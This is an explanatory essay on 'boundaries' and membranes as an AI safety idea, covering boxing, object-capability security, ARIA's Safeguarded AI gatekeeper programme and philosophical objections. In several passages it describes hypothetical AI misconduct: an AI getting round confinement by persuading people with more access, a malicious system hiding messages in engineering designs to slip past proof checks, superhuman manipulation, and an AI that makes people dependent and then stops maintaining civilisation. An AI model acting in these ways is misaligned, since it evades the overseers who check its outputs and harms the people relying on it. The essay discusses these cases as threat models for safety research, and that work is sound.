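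Critch also discusses confinement, or "boxing", which means letting an AI affect the outside world only through a few restricted channels. He advises defining the box by the flow of information rather than by our preferences. Some people had argued that boxing would be unnecessary if alignment succeeded, because the AI would know that we preferred it to stay in the box. But if an AI can answer a question only by choosing one of eight prepared options, each answer carries at most three bits, regardless of the AI's goals or its beliefs about our wishes. Engineers can check that limit without understanding the AI's goals, but the limit doesn't prevent the AI from choosing the worst option. This is why Dalrymple wants to verify the plans that come out of the box as well as the box itself.

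Critch's most detailed example is an electrician, which he uses to explain "scoped consequentialism", in which an agent pursues a goal but only within a defined scope. An electrician who was an ordinary consequentialist would choose whatever had the best consequences, and so might sneak into your house and unplug a heater to save you from electrical trouble later. A real electrician needs your permission to come in, so you are the boundary between the electrician and your home. Once you have given permission, the agreed repairs become the boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life.

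The scope also covers how the work is done, including what the electrician should and shouldn't be thinking about, so Critch thinks it is a mistake to combine the goal and the scope into one objective for the AI to maximise. He allows for small crossings, such as an electrician who overhears a phone call and makes a joke. But if the electrician rigged your thermostat to email your mother from your account and ask her to bring wire cutters, that would violate a boundary. Although the email is about the repair, your thermostat isn't supposed to send emails.

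Measuring information flow can't show what a thermostat is "supposed to" do, because that depends on custom and on what you agreed to. Critch wanted to distinguish boundaries from social norms, but here he needs the norms to decide which crossings matter. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Miyazono makes a similar point about property and the sovereignty of communities, whose boundaries vary with law and custom. Miyazono suggests that developers could build systems to match the boundaries the law already protects. That would be practical, but it would lose some of the objectivity that made boundaries attractive.

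### Access only by permission

Miller's field has worked for decades with boundaries that programmers create rather than find in nature. On an ordinary computer, a program you run can usually do most of what you can do. A photo editor that needs only one picture may also be able to read your letters, and then so can anyone who takes control of the editor.

Object-capability security, the approach Miller works on, uses the opposite default, under which a process can access only what it has been given permission for. The permission, called a capability, both identifies a thing and allows its holder to use it. When you open a picture in the editor, the system gives the editor a capability for that file, and the editor has no way even to refer to any other file. If it needs a second program to adjust the colours, it can pass on access to the picture but not to your letters, because it never had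 access to them. A holder can also pass on less access than it has, such as permission to read a file but not change it. The aim is to give every part of a system only the authority it needs to do its job, so that a mistake or a break-in does limited damage.

People and institutions already use versions of this. A hotel guest gets a key to one room, and a company may let its treasurer sign cheques up to a certain amount. Duettmann's *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* compares such computing methods with norms people developed for cooperating. Among these norms, the rule against violence protects physical boundaries and informed consent protects cognitive ones. The hope is to extend both traditions to cooperation between people and AI systems. If you asked an AI to book a trip, you might give it your travel dates and a payment limit of £500, but not access to your email account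 or your bank password.

This approach avoids the problem of finding where boundaries are, which occupied most of the mathematical work. Programmers don't need a theory of Markov blankets to know where one process stops and another starts, because they wrote the rules. The approach also doesn't require the AI to want to respect boundaries. As Lakin understands him, Miller thinks safety comes from good security, not from the absence of threats.

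But the rules only hold where something enforces them. An operating system can refuse a program's request, but it can't stop a virus from entering someone's lungs. An AI can also get around its limits by persuading someone with more access to act for it. In *Protecting agent boundaries*, Lakin gives examples of defences that extend beyond computers. They include AI assistants that filter out manipulative information, faster vaccines and personal antibody printers. The post also cites Miller and Duettmann's ideas for "active shields" against physical threats. These defences would make people harder to harm, but they would first have to be built, and then keep up with attackers' methods.

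### The British programme

Dalrymple got the chance to pursue his plan when he became director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme now has £59 million. In March 2024 he added a note to his Open Agency Architecture post, in which he wrote that the programme's thesis had made the draft largely outdated. He had stopped using the plan's name as a proper noun, but still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

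That thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), keeps the world-models and the proofs but starts with smaller tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. It proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let an autonomous system operate only if a proof showed that it was safe enough. The thesis never mentions boundaries, membranes or Markov blankets. Its example of a safety requirement is about harm:

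P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The limit applies to the probability of harming anybody at all, so 10,000 separate deployments, each exactly at the limit, would on average produce about one in which someone was harmed. Because the AI is compared with doing nothing, it isn't blamed for a cancer that would have developed anyway. Poisoned water would count against it if the poison made someone ill, so no separate goal is needed for that. All of this depends on the definition of "harm", which the thesis leaves to modellers in each application. That definition could include boundary violations, but the thesis doesn't propose this. In a later revision, Dalrymple also accepted some weaker guarantees, including estimates that become correct only as the amount of computation approaches infinity.

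The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple had planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that each frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that the process of selecting a team would probably end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately, and the agency did so, moving the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's mathematical tools.

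ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because it can restrain an AI only if the people running that AI choose to use the gatekeeper.

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported on 30 April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as director. Ammann had helped to shape the programme from the start, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026 and says the change was also made because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI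 agents write software and other designs with proofs of correctness. It starts with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

The new thesis still includes requirements that limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. It uses the word "boundary" only for the boundaries between organisations and the one between hardware and software, never in Critch's sense. So neither thesis makes the programme a test of whether boundaries can supply the prohibitions Dalrymple was looking for.

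Its current work is closer to Miller's concerns. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. When it changed course, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. Critch's original list of boundaries includes firewalls, and engineers can write a specification for a firewall, unlike for a person's boundary.

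## Would people be safe if their boundaries were respected?

Lakin makes his main case in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, posted in January 2024. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, a nation stays sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Lakin therefore suggests that an agent's safety may largely be the preservation of its membrane. He means the bare minimum of safety. If your membrane is intact, you stay alive and in charge of what is inside it, but you may not get anything you want from the outside world.

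Lakin's examples show at most that an intact membrane is necessary for a person's safety, not that it is sufficient. He thought it would give "a good chunk" of safety but not all of it, and he asked for examples of harm that doesn't involve piercing a membrane.

### What counts as piercing

A commenter sent Lakin seven cases and asked which were piercings. Dalrymple answered each one after defining a piercing by comparing two models of a person and their surroundings. Both models divide the world into the same parts. In the closed model, the outside can affect the person only through perception, while the open model allows any influence across the boundary. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the closed model's predictions worse, relative to those of the best open model, than they would have been without the act.

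Suppose the closed model's error in predicting what someone does next is 3.0 bits, and the open model's is 2.9. A passer-by starts singing, the person becomes harder to predict, and the errors rise to 3.5 and 3.4. The gap is still 0.1 bits, so the singing is not a piercing. Suppose the passer-by then injects the person with a sedative. The closed model still predicts walking and talking, so its error jumps to 9 bits, while an open model that includes the needle has an error of only 2. The gap is now 7 bits, so the injection is a piercing. This definition measures only the leak that a particular act causes, whereas infiltration measures everything that leaks in.

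| Case | Is it piercing? | Dalrymple's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | An AI would need a separate goal of providing food |
| Withholding a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
| Encasing their house in concrete with them inside | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
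| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an advert | Definitely not | The person offering the trade didn't corrupt their judgement |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the model already covers the advert's effect |

Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. He thinks a sound pierces the boundary if it causes damage or goes beyond the conditions in which the senses normally work. Lakin is more interested in who should prevent distraction than in how to classify it. He thinks the distracted person should usually learn to be less distractible, but that society rightly blames someone who blows an airhorn in your ear.

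In the concrete house example, a person's protection depends heavily on the model used to predict their behavior. Dalrymple pointed out that if the person is already a prisoner, adding more concrete doesn't increase prediction error. By the same reasoning, a model of typical people would give less protection to someone who can't walk, because it is already wrong about where they can go. An AI would need a model that fitted the individual.

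On food, Lakin suggested that membranes might extend to include property. The commenter objected that his food sources belonged to a farmer. The farmer would then have a complaint, but the people who starved would not.

Another commenter asked whether Dalrymple was sure that withholding a cure doesn't violate a boundary, even when the disease is about to violate that boundary. His definition seems to commit him to this view, since the disease does the piercing and the person with the cure only stands by. But Dalrymple also hoped that boundaries could protect people from pandemics. An AI that only avoids piercing boundaries itself could let a virus spread. To stop the virus, it would also need a duty to prevent other things from piercing people's boundaries, and Lakin was wary of giving an AI that duty.

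Cells generally let viruses in, and one commenter asks how this differs from taking in nutrients if we can't mention the cell's preferences. Under Dalrymple's definition, the difference may be that a model of a healthy cell still predicts well after the cell absorbs sugar, but fails once a virus takes over the cell's machinery. However, infected cells are also common, so someone has to decide that the model should describe healthy ones.

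### Persuasion

Dalrymple was least happy with the advert case. He thought a stimulus more powerful than any people had met before would pierce the boundary. But existing advertising is "already pretty bad", and a model of ordinary human interaction has to include it. He called this a weak point of the concept and asked for more criteria to guard against psychological harm, including persuasion by a superhuman AI.

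Dalrymple's bluntest remedy was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Human-level AIs in a sandbox would examine each action the system proposed and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. He also mentioned a criterion for deception, which he credited to Mariven. It requires modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he admitted isn't entirely accurate.

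A ban on messages would have to cover designs too. In another comment, Dalrymple warned that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that it then proved safe. He expected training that penalises needless complexity to make this risk acceptable, and hoped to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. The ban would still allow a lot of useful work, such as robots installing solar panels while talking to people only from a highly structured script.

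One reply was that a ban was "probably not on the table", because companies and countries were already using such systems against each other. Dalrymple later gave different advice. In comments under his username, davidad, he writes that some language models in 2024 were already strong enough to shape their users' beliefs and values. He says he took a week off from them in late 2024, and again in 2025, to talk to humans before deciding whether to continue. He now advises people to insist on honesty, learn to detect subtle deceptions and shape their conversations until they endorse how those conversations affect them.

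Dalrymple had also written a short story in which almost everyone at an AI company comes to believe that its model is good. The story leaves open whether they are right. He predicted that he would come to believe the same of real models whether or not it was true, and he says he now does. A measure of infiltration couldn't distinguish the case where the employees are right from the case where they are wrong, because in both the model persuades people by talking to them.

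A commenter on Lakin's explanation of Markov blankets argued that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses doesn't help much if your senses are enough to hijack you. The attack may not even have to arrive in a recognisable form. Someone trying to understand a hostile environment builds a mental model of it from clues, and could construct something harmful in their own head, like a programmer who writes a virus by guesswork and runs it. The commenter thought that people surrounded by a superintelligence that didn't filter what reached them might have to "go completely blind for a very long time". Lakin agreed that guarding the side channels wasn't enough.

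### Consent

A boundary that nothing may cross would also be dangerous. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without boundary protocols, an overzealous protector could block the surgery, and the patient could do nothing about it.

In Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, paramecia exchange DNA, and each opens its boundary by its own decision. This is a simple case of what a protocol has to achieve. Critch speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols of this kind, and he suspects that a theorem about this can be proved. He also recommends the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, as a model. He sees science as a highly intelligent non-human institution which, under the report, should respect people's ability to make decisions.

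Surgery is a harder case than the exchange of DNA because a patient under anaesthetic can't make decisions. The protocol has to rely on an earlier decision and settle what it covers, for instance if the surgeon finds a second tumour. It also has to reject consent obtained by manipulation, which brings back the problem of persuasion. Dalrymple hoped that Critch and others at the workshops could supply the missing mathematics.

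*Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution*, posted later in February 2024, draws on a conversation with Critch about protocols. It distinguishes acts that violate a boundary from acts that destroy it. Injecting someone with harmless saline against their will violates their boundary, while injecting them with a deadly poison dissolves it. Preventing dissolution matters more for safety than preventing violation.

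A commenter added that enough violations can amount to dissolution, as when someone has to accept saline injections several times a day, or thieves rob a house so often that its owner can't accumulate property. This makes it harder to choose how to combine measurements of infiltration over time. Taking the maximum would register a single stabbing, but it would give a thousand injections the same score as one.

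In some cases people must choose a boundary before anyone can ask for consent. Miyazono asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if the body's boundary depends on life continuing. He also asks how much of a toxin you may give someone. The carbon dioxide in your breath is presumably fine, and perhaps a little alcohol, but he can't think of a rule that would settle every case. He guesses that boundaries found in nature might be enough for preserving life. His questions about the fetus and euthanasia make that doubtful, since people who agree on the biology still disagree about both.

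### Too thin or too thick

Another commenter doubted that any reasonably precise definition of a membrane could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. If the membrane is thin, there will be easily described ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it. If it is thick enough to prevent this, people will pierce each other's membranes all the time. Suppose yours includes quiet evenings at home and your neighbour's includes playing the drums. No AI can respect both, so you need a theory of implied consent to decide who should give way, and the membrane no longer helps with that.

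Someone replied that this was a claim about every possible membrane without a step-by-step argument. That is fair, but another comment offers a conjecture that would partly fill the gap. The commenter expects someone to prove that most conditions on the membrane that don't refer to anything inside it will either let an adversary damage the inside or be so restrictive that they do damage themselves. This result would be about conditions chosen at random, with simpler ones more likely to be chosen. Researchers don't choose at random, so a good definition could still exist as a rare exception.

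Some of the proposed counterexamples also fail if an AI has to respect everyone's membrane. One commenter suggested that killing someone's family would harm that person without piercing their membrane, but it would pierce the family's membranes. Isolating someone is a better counterexample, because it can be done without touching anybody.

Another suggestion was to give membranes to friendships, families and companies as well, with most of the weight still going to individual humans. This might cover isolation. But friends sometimes choose to end a friendship, as the commenter noticed, and this shouldn't count as a failure. The theory would have to take into account what the friends want, which brings back the preferences that Critch had hoped to do without. The objection seems right that membranes alone are not sufficient, though neither Lakin nor Dalrymple claimed they were.

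### An AI that stops helping

A reader of the compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everybody would die even though the AI had respected their boundaries. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* claimed more broadly that no finite list of duties would ensure existential safety, and that a rule against interfering with other people's boundaries could lead to a dystopia.

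Lakin argued that when Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him a piece of herself and he plans around it. If she backs out on terms they never agreed to, she has stolen something from him and violated his membrane. On this view, an AI that agreed to support people and then stopped would also be stealing from them.

Treating broken promises as theft works only if the AI made an agreement, and people can come to depend on a system that never promised them anything. It also moves the discussion from causal separation to contract law. A separate goal of keeping people fed would deal with the scenario more directly. Another option is to compare the AI's conduct with a world in which it never took over the economy, instead of with an AI that stops work today. Stopping would then no longer look like a mere omission, because people in that world would still know how to farm, and the AI has made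 them far worse off.

### An AI that wants to hurt Steve

Thomas Cederborg, one of the researchers Lakin funded, is concerned with deliberate attacks. Suppose Bob hates Steve and knows him well. Bob could have an AI create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without telling Steve. Nothing inside Steve's membrane would change, and Bob wouldn't need any information from inside it because his memories of Steve would be enough.

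Cederborg accepts that designers could close this loophole, for example by giving the new minds membranes too, so that hurting them counts as piercing. But he thinks such patches won't protect Steve from an AI that can think of attacks no human would think of, just as they won't keep such an AI in a box. Making the AI want to respect membranes doesn't solve the problem, because it can, without contradiction, want both to hurt Steve and to leave his membrane alone.

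He therefore wants the protection to start earlier, when the AI acquires its goals. He considers a powerful AI that acts on its own and takes its goals from billions of people, treating them all by the same rules. He argues that Steve's membrane must then include the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts. Otherwise, a small group of fanatics who want heretics punished could dominate the AI's goals, and Steve would have no meaningful say.

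The membrane can't include everything Steve cares about, because he and someone else might both care about the same historical monument and want different things done with it. Cederborg avoids this contradiction by extending the membrane only to the choice of preferences. He says the feature is necessary, so designers can reject proposals that clearly lack it. But he also says it is far from sufficient, so an AI that has it may still do things Steve finds unacceptable.

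This is very different from a cell membrane. An AI can form a preference about Steve without affecting him, so what Cederborg wants for him is closer to a right to be consulted. The argument is also weaker against Dalrymple's plan, which avoids giving control of the world to an AI with its own goals. But proving that a policy meets the plan's requirements doesn't help if those requirements leave out a needed protection.

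Dalrymple would protect the heretics differently, by letting an AI choose only among Pareto improvements, which here means changes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence. Punishing heretics would make them worse off, so the AI couldn't do it. Cederborg objects that among billions of people no such changes exist. He imagines two fanatics who each regard the other as a heretic and think an AI that fails to punish heretics is worse than no AI. Both would object to an AI that punished neither of them or punished everyone, and if it punished only one of them, that one would object.

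The objection depends on counting an outraged fanatic as worse off. Boundaries might help, because the AI could count only what happens to each person within their own boundary. But then it would also ignore Steve's concern for the minds Bob created, and those minds would be safe only if they had boundaries of their own.

### Rights since Nozick

Philosophers have argued about several of these problems for decades. A commenter urged people interested in boundaries to read the libertarian tradition in deontology, or duty-based ethics, "before trying to reinvent everything from scratch". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a line around them in moral space and asks when others may cross it. He treats rights as constraints on what anyone may do, so you may not violate one person's rights just to prevent two violations elsewhere.

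Lakin faced the same issue when a commenter said that most people would think it ethical to kill Hitler in 1940. He wondered whether the theory should minimise the net number of boundary violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences. Dalrymple's night watchman is named after Nozick's minimal state, but it treats as a goal what Nozick would have treated as a constraint.

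Nozick also had to account for people's need for food and water. He held that nobody may take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, because acquiring property must not leave others worse off in this way. Dalrymple's separate goals for natural resources fill a similar gap. Nozick doesn't offer a way to find the line by measurement, since he derives it from people's rights.

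The commenter also recommended the literature on republicanism, a political philosophy in which being free means nobody has arbitrary power over you. Its standard example of someone unfree is a slave whose kind master never interferes. A powerful AI that could pierce anyone's boundary but chose not to would leave people in much the same position. In the dependence scenario, they would be in the AI's power long before it stopped helping. Respect for boundaries can't change that unless people also have some means of controlling the AI.
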